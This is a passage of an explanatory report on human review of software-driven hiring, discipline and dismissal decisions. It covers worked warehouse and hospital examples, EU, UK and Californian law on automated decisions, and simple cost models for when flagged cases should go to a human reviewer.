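# Human review of automated hiring, discipline and dismissal decisions

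## How software hires, warns and dismisses, and where a person can step in

Algorithmic management is the use of software to wholly or partly carry out managers' tasks: assigning work, monitoring and evaluating it, and disciplining and dismissing people. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) also includes hiring. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces the term to a 2015 study of ride-hailing companies, which directed their drivers through an app instead of supervisors. The practice has since spread to warehouses, shops and hospitals.

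None of this requires artificial intelligence. Algorithmic management includes fixed rules, such as one that triggers a warning after 30 idle minutes, as well as models that vendors train on data about thousands of past employees. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that asked managers about fifteen uses, from drawing up rosters to sanctioning poor performance. Fewer firms had adopted tools for sanctioning workers (14%) than for rewarding them (23%).

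Personnel decisions are decisions to hire, reject, warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or to close a platform worker's account. Software often produces only a recommendation, meaning a score, ranking, flag or draft notice that a person should consider before anything happens. Human review is a person's check of such a recommendation, or of a decision that software has already made. An employer can also let recommendations take effect automatically, but Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues stress in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that this is a choice about how to run the organisation and that the technology does not require it.

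### Rankings, idle minutes and account flags

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how software ranks job applicants. The program extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers, scores each applicant by how closely the numbers match the job, and sorts the applicants by score into a shortlist. Recruiters read the shortlist and decide. Some employers also filter applicants before ranking them, for example by removing everyone without a work permit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns against building such a rule into a score, where a recruiter cannot find it.

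Recruiters may never see the applications that screening software does not recommend. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play short online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the play of at least 50 current employees, and the model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were labelled "recommend", and those below it "do not recommend". The average position drew 2,404 applications. One recruiter would need 80 hours to read them all at two minutes each, so the 42% of applications without a recommendation were unlikely to reach a human reader.

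In a warehouse, the data come from handheld scanner logs. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, describes in *Employee monitoring* (2024) how Amazon's French warehouses turned each scan into indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. One indicator flagged any scanner idle for ten minutes or more, another flagged gaps of one to ten minutes, and a third flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. A system that issues automatic warnings adds up figures like these and compares the total with a threshold.

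Gig platforms collect more data on workers and supervise them less in person. *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* (Sathuluri, 2026) summarises a Human Rights Watch investigation of seven US platforms, which found that they track location, speed, braking and phone use. The data feed scores that affect workers' pay, their job offers and whether they keep their accounts. A low customer rating or a pattern that resembles fraud, such as a falsified GPS position, can trigger a flag. The sanction is deactivation, in which the platform suspends or closes the account and the worker loses access to work.

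### One worker, from scan to appeal

Marta, an invented worker, fetches goods from the shelves of an invented warehouse. Her employer's thresholds come from Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), internal guidance on "time off task" (TOT) for one New York warehouse. Software drafts the notices in Marta's warehouse, but managers drafted them in New York. The thresholds are historical, because Amazon said it began averaging time off task over a longer period in June 2021, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse* (2022).

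Marta's scanner logs every item, and any gap of five minutes or more counts as time off task, with allowances for breaks and team meetings. One Tuesday in March she has four gaps totalling 37 minutes: 8 in the toilet, 11 finding a replacement for a dead scanner, 12 clearing up a spill because a supervisor told her to, and 6 waiting for a pallet. A supervisor who checked the live display during the shift would see roughly what Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* lists for Amazon's French sites: her latest error, the time of each scan, the items she scanned in the past hour, her working time and the interruptions. The display would not show the spill, but anyone who walked over could see it.

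By the end of the shift Marta has passed 30 minutes, the threshold for a first written warning, and her name appears on a manager's list with the number 37 beside it. In New York the manager was supposed to hold a "seek to understand" talk at this point and deduct time lost to real barriers. Deducting the time lost to the dead scanner would lower her total to 26, and deducting the spill instead would lower it to 25, so either deduction would spare her the warning. If the manager skips the talk, or Marta cannot remember at six in the evening what she was doing at twenty past ten, her total stays at 37.

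If it stands, the software drafts a warning with the date, the total and a box for the worker's explanation, and routes it to the human resources (HR) office for approval. The HR officer sees a tidy document with an empty explanation box. The box could be empty because Marta had no excuse or because nobody asked her.

In July Marta accumulates 41 minutes, and because she already has a first warning on file, she receives a final one. In October she accumulates 33. The software recommends dismissal because she has reached 30 minutes or more within twelve months of a final warning. Her total is 111 minutes over three days, whereas a colleague with a clean record would be dismissed only for two hours in a single day. For final warnings and dismissals, the New York guidelines required the manager and HR to question the worker in an office and take a written statement, so the July and October reviewers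 have more information than the March reviewer had. But they will probably focus on the most recent day. If one of them reviewed the March warning again and removed it, July would become a first warning and October a final one, and Marta would keep her job.

HR can still stop the notice until someone hands it to Marta. After that the dismissal has taken effect, and the affected person can only appeal, which means asking somebody to examine the decision again. In New York, hourly employees with 90 days' service could appeal certain disciplinary actions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, while agency temps could not appeal at all. If Marta's employer allows appeals against dismissal, she will already have lost wages by the time the panel considers the stored paperwork and, perhaps for the first time, her own account of the spill.

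### Wrongful flags and missed cases

Marta's March warning began as a wrongful flag (a false positive), which is a recommendation to act against someone who does not deserve it. The opposite error is a missed case (a false negative). For example, a colleague who sleeps behind the shelving for 25 minutes every afternoon never appears on a list because he or she never reaches 30 minutes.

A worker who is wrongly flagged loses wages, and possibly the next job. A missed case harms the employer, the colleagues who take on the extra work or, on a ride-hailing platform, the passenger of a dangerous driver. Whoever sets the threshold trades one group's losses against another's. With a threshold of 45 minutes, Marta would have had no warnings, but the worker who was asleep could have slept longer without being flagged.

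The Contrarian's *Your Boss Is a Piece of Software* describes what looks like a real case of software wrongly flagging a worker. Stephen Normandin had delivered parcels for Amazon in Phoenix for almost four years and had excellent ratings. In August 2020, his managers gave him predawn stops at locked apartment complexes and at delivery lockers that would not open. His ratings fell while he spent half an hour on the company's support line. Weeks later he received a letter dismissing him for falling delivery efficiency, a decision in which his manager had played no part.

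Wrongful flags can outnumber correct ones even when the software is fairly accurate, because few workers merit a warning in any given month. If 20 in 1,000 workers do, and the software flags 18 of them along with 5% of the other 980, it produces 67 flags, 49 of them wrongful. A reviewer who judged all 67 correctly would spare those 49 people but would not see the two cases the software failed to flag.

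In hiring, by contrast, recruiters mostly read the files of applicants whom the software did not flag as "do not recommend". They can catch weak applicants whom the software scored too high, but they usually miss good applicants whom it scored too low. Those applicants rarely learn of the mistake.

### Agreeing too easily, refusing too easily

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without examining them in a way that could change the result. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information suggests it is wrong. But a reviewer can also rubber-stamp without trusting the machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people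 into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. An adviser might therefore have approved a category they thought absurd.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. It is hard to diagnose from overrides alone, meaning a reviewer's decisions to depart from the recommendation. In July 2026 HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* described Amazon warehouse managers who had asked engineers to switch off software that recommended where to place staff. One manager doubted that it could tell a man 1.90 metres tall from a 67-year-old woman less than half his weight when parcels needed chasing. Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a small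 number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Perhaps those managers knew things that were missing from the software's data, or perhaps they would have placed people worse than it did, but only a comparison of results could show which.

### Before the decision, after it and above it

*Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) sorts safeguards by their position relative to the automated "loop". A human in the loop acts before a decision takes effect, as HR does with Marta's notice. A human after the loop re-examines a decision that someone contests, as the appeal panel does. Humans above the loop check the system across many workers, and might ask whether five minutes is a sensible gap or why clearing up a spill counts as idleness. Safeguards before the loop give workers a say in the system's design before the employer switches it on.

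The EDPS considers review before a decision takes effect potentially the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to prevent the harm. It is also expensive. In a 2023 blueprint, Adams-Prassl and four colleagues argue that too much compulsory review tires reviewers and leads to rubber-stamping, and they would require prior review only for termination. Such a rule is an escalation threshold. It determines which cases software may settle alone and which must go to a person. The threshold can also depend on something other than how serious the decision is. For hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* proposes that software recommend an applicant only when the evidence is sufficient and the candidates differ clearly, and otherwise request a missing fact, show a tie or defer to the recruiter.

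Appeals take less work than reviewing every decision, because reviewers only look at the cases where someone objects. But they don't help people who are afraid to object, or who never learned that software had a part in the decision.

Checks on the whole system can reveal patterns that no single file shows. Across all the pymetrics data, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants received a recommendation. The ratio is 0.9, and US regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about one in ten fell below four-fifths for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Even a careful recruiter could not have noticed this by reviewing a single application. Such a finding does not reverse individual decisions, though, so Marta would still need someone to look at her March warning.

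### Three questions to keep apart

Human review raises three separate questions: whether a person was involved, whether that person could have changed the outcome, and whether their involvement improved it. People debating human review often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

The HR officer who approved Marta's March warning was certainly involved, but it is less clear whether the officer could have changed the outcome. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of overriding the system, the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. The officer had the means but lacked the information. Cancelling the warning on a hunch would have changed the outcome and been right for Marta, but the same hunch about a worker who really had been asleep would have missed a real violation.

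Meaningful review is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The EDPS's definition also requires the review to improve decisions. It is safer to leave that requirement out, because a reviewer who has all four can still make decisions worse, and whether that happens has to be measured.

Each kind of evidence on human review covers only part of the subject. Statutes and official guidance establish whether an employer must involve a person and what powers that person must have, but not what happens in practice. Decision models can be used to calculate when sending a case to a person would improve results, given assumptions about how often the person and the software err. Experiments come closest to showing whether outcomes improve, because the researcher can plant the errors and so knows the right answer, though participants rarely have to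 face the worker afterwards. Workplace records show how often reviewers depart from recommendations, but seldom show who was right. Court files can show in detail who opened a case and what that person was able to do, but only for the few workers whose disputes reached court. Appeal figures show how often a second review reverses a decision, among the people who asked for one.

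## What the law requires of the person who reviews

Suppose the HR officer who approved Marta's March warning looked at it for thirty seconds and clicked "approve". Whether that counts as human review in law depends on where Marta works and on the few words that trigger a statute's duties. The most important word is "solely" in the EU, "meaningful" in Britain and, from July 2027, often "primarily" in California.

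### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so a rejected job application can count too. A first written warning is harder to classify because it may have no immediate effect but can later lead to dismissal.

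Article 22 of the GDPR allows an employer to automate a decision fully only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent seldom helps employers, because EU regulators doubt that employees can refuse freely. The contract exception is more useful. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So the GDPR sometimes allows software to reject an applicant whose file nobody has read, as long as the applicant can use these rights afterwards.

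Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 merely by putting a person at the end of an automated process. A decision is still "solely" automated if that person routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Guidelines do not bind courts, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court reasoned in much the same way about Uber's account closures.

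By that standard Marta's HR officer is a doubtful case. The officer could have cancelled the warning, but looked at a total and an empty box. If a court found that the review was token, the warning would count as solely automated, and if it also counted as significant, the employer would need one of the three exceptions. If the court accepted the review, Article 22 would not apply, and Marta would lose the right it gives her to contest the decision. A mediocre review that just passes can therefore leave a worker with fewer rights than no review.

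In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a score about a person is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether someone will repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the judgment as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the bank made the decision. If that were right, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation under Article 22, because SCHUFA had not decided anything, and the bank had not automated its decision and did not know how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

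Hiring scores resemble credit scores in this respect. When a vendor such as pymetrics labels applicants "do not recommend" and recruiters never open those files, the employer seems to draw strongly on the label. But the ruling doesn't settle every such case. SCHUFA was a separate company that scored people for its own business, whereas many hiring vendors process data on an employer's instructions, which would leave the employer responsible. The Court also did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. An employer whose reviewers cancel a third of the warnings they review could argue that its case is different, so override rates could become evidence in court.

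### A pending EU change and a British one

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a "digital omnibus" amending many digital laws at once. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The first draft of the member states' position in the Council removed the change, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

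The 22 June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it appears to keep the Commission's view of the contract exception, under which an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a person could have taken it. A person could take almost any personnel decision, so this view would allow much of the automated hiring that the word "necessary" now rules out.

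None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin noted on 24 November in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 remains unchanged until the negotiations finish.

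In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. Employers may now take most significant decisions by software alone, without having to fit an exception. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In the terms introduced earlier, this moves the compulsory human from "in the loop" to "after the loop". Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

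The same Act put the regulators' test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. If Marta worked in Britain, her employer could lawfully send her a warning that no person had seen. Even if someone had approved it with a thirty-second click, her employer would still have to look again if she objected.

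### A person must take the decision on gig platforms

The EU has gone furthest for gig workers. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees. They apply to systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot avoid them by having someone approve the software's recommendation. Marta's warehouse is not a platform, so she could not use these rules.

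Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how individual automated or software-supported decisions affect the people who work through the platform, including whether they are treated equally. Workers' representatives must be involved in the evaluation and receive its findings. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repetition and, if appropriate, change the system or stop using it.

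Platforms must employ enough reviewers and give them the competence, training and authority to do the work, including to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise reviewers for doing their job. Such protection is rare in the rules on human review. Advisers in Polish job centres could have cited a rule against reprisals when their managers discouraged changes.

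The last paragraph of Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any decision that does equivalent harm. Software can still recommend a suspension, but it can't impose one, even for an hour. The paragraph makes no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, a person must be available to block the driver. Platforms could fairly call this slow and costly, but a driver's income stops as soon as the account is suspended, and a review a week later will not restore the lost week of work.

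The law is less clear about how much thought the human must give. The requirements for competence, training and authority apply to the people who oversee and evaluate the system, while the paragraph on suspensions mentions only "a human being". A platform might hire someone to confirm 300 deactivations an hour and argue that a human had made each decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court refused to let a formal division of labour defeat the purpose of the rule, which suggests that this argument would fail, but courts have had little time to settle the point. Article 11 of the directive and Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization cover what a worker can demand after the decision.

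A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts. Human Rights Watch reported in *EU* (2026) that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft as of late November.

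Gig workers in the other 23 countries generally cannot sue a private company under the directive, because their states have not yet adopted it. They can still rely on the GDPR, which applies without national legislation. The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting rules on whistle-blowers. Some of the remaining laws may also disappoint workers. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, warned in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) that Czechia could use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors.

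### The AI Act's overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many personnel systems as "high-risk". Annex III lists AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and AI that managers use to decide on promotion and termination, allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, and monitor performance. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably does not cover Marta's 30-minute threshold, but it would cover a model that predicted which pickers would miss their targets.

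Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The vendor must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. It is unclear how a vendor could show that it has done this, though a sentence in the manual might formally be enough.

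Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, tell workers and their representatives before using it, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. That minimum is short for a disciplinary record. Marta's first warning came in March and her dismissal in October, so even if the Act covered her employer's system, the log behind the warning could have been deleted before anyone had reason to check it.

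Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. One trained overseer could monitor a system that rejects 10,000 applicants and be able to reverse any rejection without being required to read any of them. Article 22 of the GDPR still determines whether someone has to look at the individual case.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but the AI part of the omnibus postponed them and has become law, unlike the part on data protection. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* confirms that these include the systems in Annex III. The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital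 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law (full text in CalMatters' *SB 947*, 2026) covers discipline and termination but not hiring. It applies to "automated decision systems", which it defines as processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment. It exempts calculators and databases. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, attendance analytics and productivity scores could qualify, so California's law might cover Marta's software even though the AI Act probably doesn't.

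The duties depend on how heavily the employer relies on the system:

- An employer may not rely solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
- An employer that relies on the output less than that has no duty to corroborate the decision or notify the employee.

The statute does not define "primarily". If a manager receives a recommendation to dismiss a worker, adds two lines about the worker's attitude and signs, the employer can say that the manager's opinion was decisive and the software was one factor among several. But once someone demonstrates that the employer used a system for the decision, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer may therefore treat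 every flagged case as one of primary reliance, because corroborating a decision is easier than proving later what a manager was thinking. However, an employee who receives no notice may never suspect that software was involved, so the burden may never shift.

To corroborate a decision, the reviewer can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The statute also allows the reviewer to use the data that went into the system's output, which is a serious weakness. An officer who reopened Marta's scanner log would find the same four gaps totaling 37 minutes and could call the warning corroborated, even though the log contains nothing about the spill.

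If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This formally gives the reviewer a veto, but the statute sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or independence. Unlike the European directive, it also does not explicitly protect people who override outputs. Its ban on retaliation covers employees who exercise their rights under the law or assist its enforcement. A reviewer punished for rejecting too many recommendations would have to argue that rejecting them counted as one of these activities.

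When an employer has relied primarily on a system, it must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also tell the employee whom to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The employer does not have to reveal what evidence the reviewer consulted, and the law creates no right to appeal.

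Enforcement is limited. The state's Labor Commissioner may investigate and issue citations, and public prosecutors can sue. The penalty is $500 per violation, so a warehouse that issued 1,000 unlawful warnings would owe $500,000 if each counted as one violation. Courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop violating the law. Employees cannot sue for lost wages under the law, a limit that an article in the National Law Review criticizes. That article predicts that employees will recover penalties on the state's behalf under a separate statute, the Private Attorneys General Act, while the analysis for employers predicts only that some will try. Unions can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

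### How the bill shrank

SB 947 is a second attempt at SB 7, which passed both houses in 2025 before Newsom vetoed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, and to tell job applicants that software would play a part in hiring. It would also have covered independent contractors. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the notice requirements were unfocused and would burden companies that used harmless tools. SB 947 doesn't require advance notice, and employers have to disclose the use of a system only after it was the primary basis for a decision.

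Legislators narrowed the new bill further. An early version required a notice whenever a system had assisted in a decision, while a later version required one only when the employer had primarily relied on the system. Legislators also removed the right to sue for damages and replaced a copy of twelve months of the worker's data with a "description" of the data. The bill still applied to deactivation in June 2026, according to *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment. The final version replaced "worker" with "employee" almost everywhere and removed deactivation from its main provisions.

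The change from "worker" to "employee" excludes most gig workers. California treats app-based drivers as independent contractors if the platform meets certain conditions, so a driver whose account an algorithm closes will usually have no claim. The word "deactivation" remains in the clause on the burden of proof, probably by oversight, and "worker" remains in the ban on using a system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. A driver's lawyer might try to build a case on these words, but the statute defines only "employee", and it gives employees the rights to a notice and to a description of the data.

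### A flagged absence that was protected leave

In an invented example, Owen works at a Californian hospital in September 2027. Software that analyses timecards finds that he missed six shifts in two weeks and recommends dismissing him. He was caring for his mother after her stroke. California's family leave law lets eligible employees take up to twelve weeks a year for such care and forbids employers from dismissing them for taking it. HR had approved Owen's leave but recorded the approval in a separate program that the timecard software cannot read.

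If the software sends the dismissal letter by itself, the hospital has relied solely on it and has broken SB 947.

Suppose an HR officer opens the timecards, sees six shifts without a clock-in and confirms the dismissal. The hospital has relied primarily on the software, and a human has checked the output against the data that produced it. Read literally, the statute may require no more than that. The hospital truthfully notifies Owen that a human corroborated the output. It has still acted unlawfully, because the family leave law protects him regardless of how carefully anyone reviewed the case, and SB 947 separately forbids using a system to violate employment law. Owen's claim for lost wages would also come from the family leave law.

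A better reviewer also opens the leave records, which takes perhaps two minutes. The timecards correctly showed that Owen was absent, but the recommendation was misleading, and the hospital is no longer allowed to use it. SB 947 lets each officer choose which records to open. A European court that applied the 2018 guidelines would have stronger grounds to fault the first officer, because under those guidelines the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

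In a last variant, Owen's supervisor has complained about him for months, and the hospital says it dismissed him mainly because of those complaints. It sends no notice. Owen would have to find out some other way that software had flagged him before the burden of proof could shift to the hospital.

### What regulators accept as meaningful

The statutes describe the reviewer only vaguely, and data protection authorities have tried to be more specific. In AI guidance that predates the 2025 Act, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the software. If reviewers routinely agree with it and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

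In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published advice on meaningful human intervention. The advice covers the individual reviewer as well as the design of the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. A competent reviewer can fail because of time pressure or a screen that presents the information badly, so the employer has to fix those problems too. Under the EDPS's four conditions, described in the previous section, the reviewer's own intentions must also fit the role.

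California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar test in binding rules, which businesses covered by the state's privacy law must follow from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These rules also cover hiring, and SB 947 leaves them in force. A large Californian employer may therefore face a stricter standard for its reviewers under privacy law than under SB 947, the statute on automated management.

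Of these authorities, the ICO comes closest to offering a measurable sign of rubber-stamping with its remark about routine agreement, but an approval rate means little until someone has independently checked a sample of the cases. In the earlier example, 49 of the 67 flags were wrongful. A reviewer who judged every case correctly would have overridden 73% of the flags, and one who approved 64 would have let through at least 46 wrongful ones. But if the software had flagged only people who merited a warning, approving every flag would have been right. None of the rules on individual review requires an independent check, and the closest requirement is the platform directive's evaluation every two years.

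An employer could satisfy most of these duties on paper with a training certificate, a job description that mentions authority, and a log of reviewers' clicks. No legal text can show whether the reviewers fulfill those duties in practice.

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer | Required record | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Has authority and competence to change the decision (guidelines) | None for each review, but the employer must be able to prove compliance | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation |
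| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes when the person asks | Information to the person about the decision | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Decision that software takes or supports; a human must take suspensions and terminations | Overseers have competence, training, authority and protection from reprisals | Evaluation at least every two years | Fines up to the GDPR's ceiling, and national penalties |
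| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI in hiring or management, from 2 December 2027 | Has competence, training, authority and support | Logs for at least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher |
| California SB 947 | Primary reliance on a system for discipline or termination, from 1 July 2027 | "A human" who corroborates the decision | Written notice to the employee | $500 per violation; court orders and punitive damages |

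## Decision models of when a case should go to a person

Apart from requirements such as the platform directive's rule on suspensions, the law mostly leaves employers to decide which recommendations a person should review. Decision models weigh the cost of a reviewer's time against the harm of a wrongful dismissal. They set the escalation threshold where the harm a review prevents equals the cost of the review. The harm prevented depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong.

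### Base rates and reviewers' hours

Suppose a company has 10,000 workers, of whom 100 (1%) merit action. If its software flags 90% of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flags are correct because, as in the earlier example of 67 flags, few workers merit action.

US security agencies faced the same problem with lie detectors. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advised the federal government not to rely on polygraphs to screen current or prospective employees, even though the tests performed well above chance in investigations of specific crimes. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) described the remaining choice as either sacrificing the careers of many loyal employees to improve an agency's chance of catching a threat or paying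 for slow investigations of everyone who failed the test.

The second option is for people to review the flags, and its value depends on how many of the 495 wrongful flags they catch. If they catch 90%, about 50 wrongful flags remain, and nearly two in three of all remaining flags are right. If they catch 10%, about 446 remain, and five in six of all remaining flags are wrong. Reviewing all 585 cases takes 195 hours at 20 minutes each, or 19.5 hours at 2 minutes each.

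If a 20-minute review caught 90% of wrongful flags and a 2-minute review caught only 10%, the shorter reviews would save about 175 hours and let through 396 more wrongful flags. That is about 27 minutes of reviewers' time saved for each additional worker wronged. These catch rates are assumptions and may not hold in practice.

That saving may disappear if errors the reviewer misses create extra work later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team with this problem in *Queue & AI*. In one of their calibrations, AI cuts the average time per task from an hour to 0.85 hours, but tasks wait longer at low and moderate workloads because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. In the example above, if half of the 396 workers appealed and each appeal took an hour, the company would spend 198 hours on appeals to save 175 hours on reviews.

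### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the chance that a dismissal recommendation is correct, *C* the cost of a wrongful dismissal, *R* the cost of a review, and *q* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches. Assume for now that the reviewer never overturns a correct recommendation.

Without a review, the expected cost of acting on the recommendation is (1 − *p*)*C*. With a review, it is *R* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*C*, because someone has to pay for the review and some errors still get through. The review pays when the second sum is smaller than the first:

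*q*(1 − *p*)*C* > *R*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *R*/(*qC*)

Suppose a review costs $50 and a wrongful dismissal costs $10,000. With a perfect reviewer (*q* = 1), every recommendation with less than a 99.5% chance of being right should go to a person. With a reviewer who catches one error in ten (*q* = 0.1), the limit drops to 95%. The limit reaches zero at *q* = 0.005, and for any lower *q* a review is not worth $50 even if every recommendation is wrong.

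The right threshold depends on the reviewer as well as the software. A recommendation with a 97% chance of being right carries an expected loss of $300. A perfect reviewer removes all of that loss for $50, while the poor reviewer removes only $30 for the same price. A vendor that ships its product with a fixed confidence threshold therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that its customers' reviewers have a certain level of skill.

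This result is somewhat perverse, because an employer whose HR office rubber-stamps everything could use it to justify reviewing less. But the formula only compares a review with letting the recommendation stand, and leaves out other options, such as improving the reviewers. For an average flag in the example (*p* of about 0.15), a $50 review that catches 90% of errors saves about $7,600 before its own cost, while a $5 review that catches 10% saves about $850. Both have limits above 99%, so the threshold would send nearly the same cases to either reviewer and does not reflect how much more the better review saves.

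The company could also ignore the flags. Acting on all 585 without review would mean 90 deserved actions and 495 wrongful ones. Ignoring every flag is therefore better than acting on every flag, unless leaving a deserved case alone is more than five and a half times as bad as punishing someone wrongly.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

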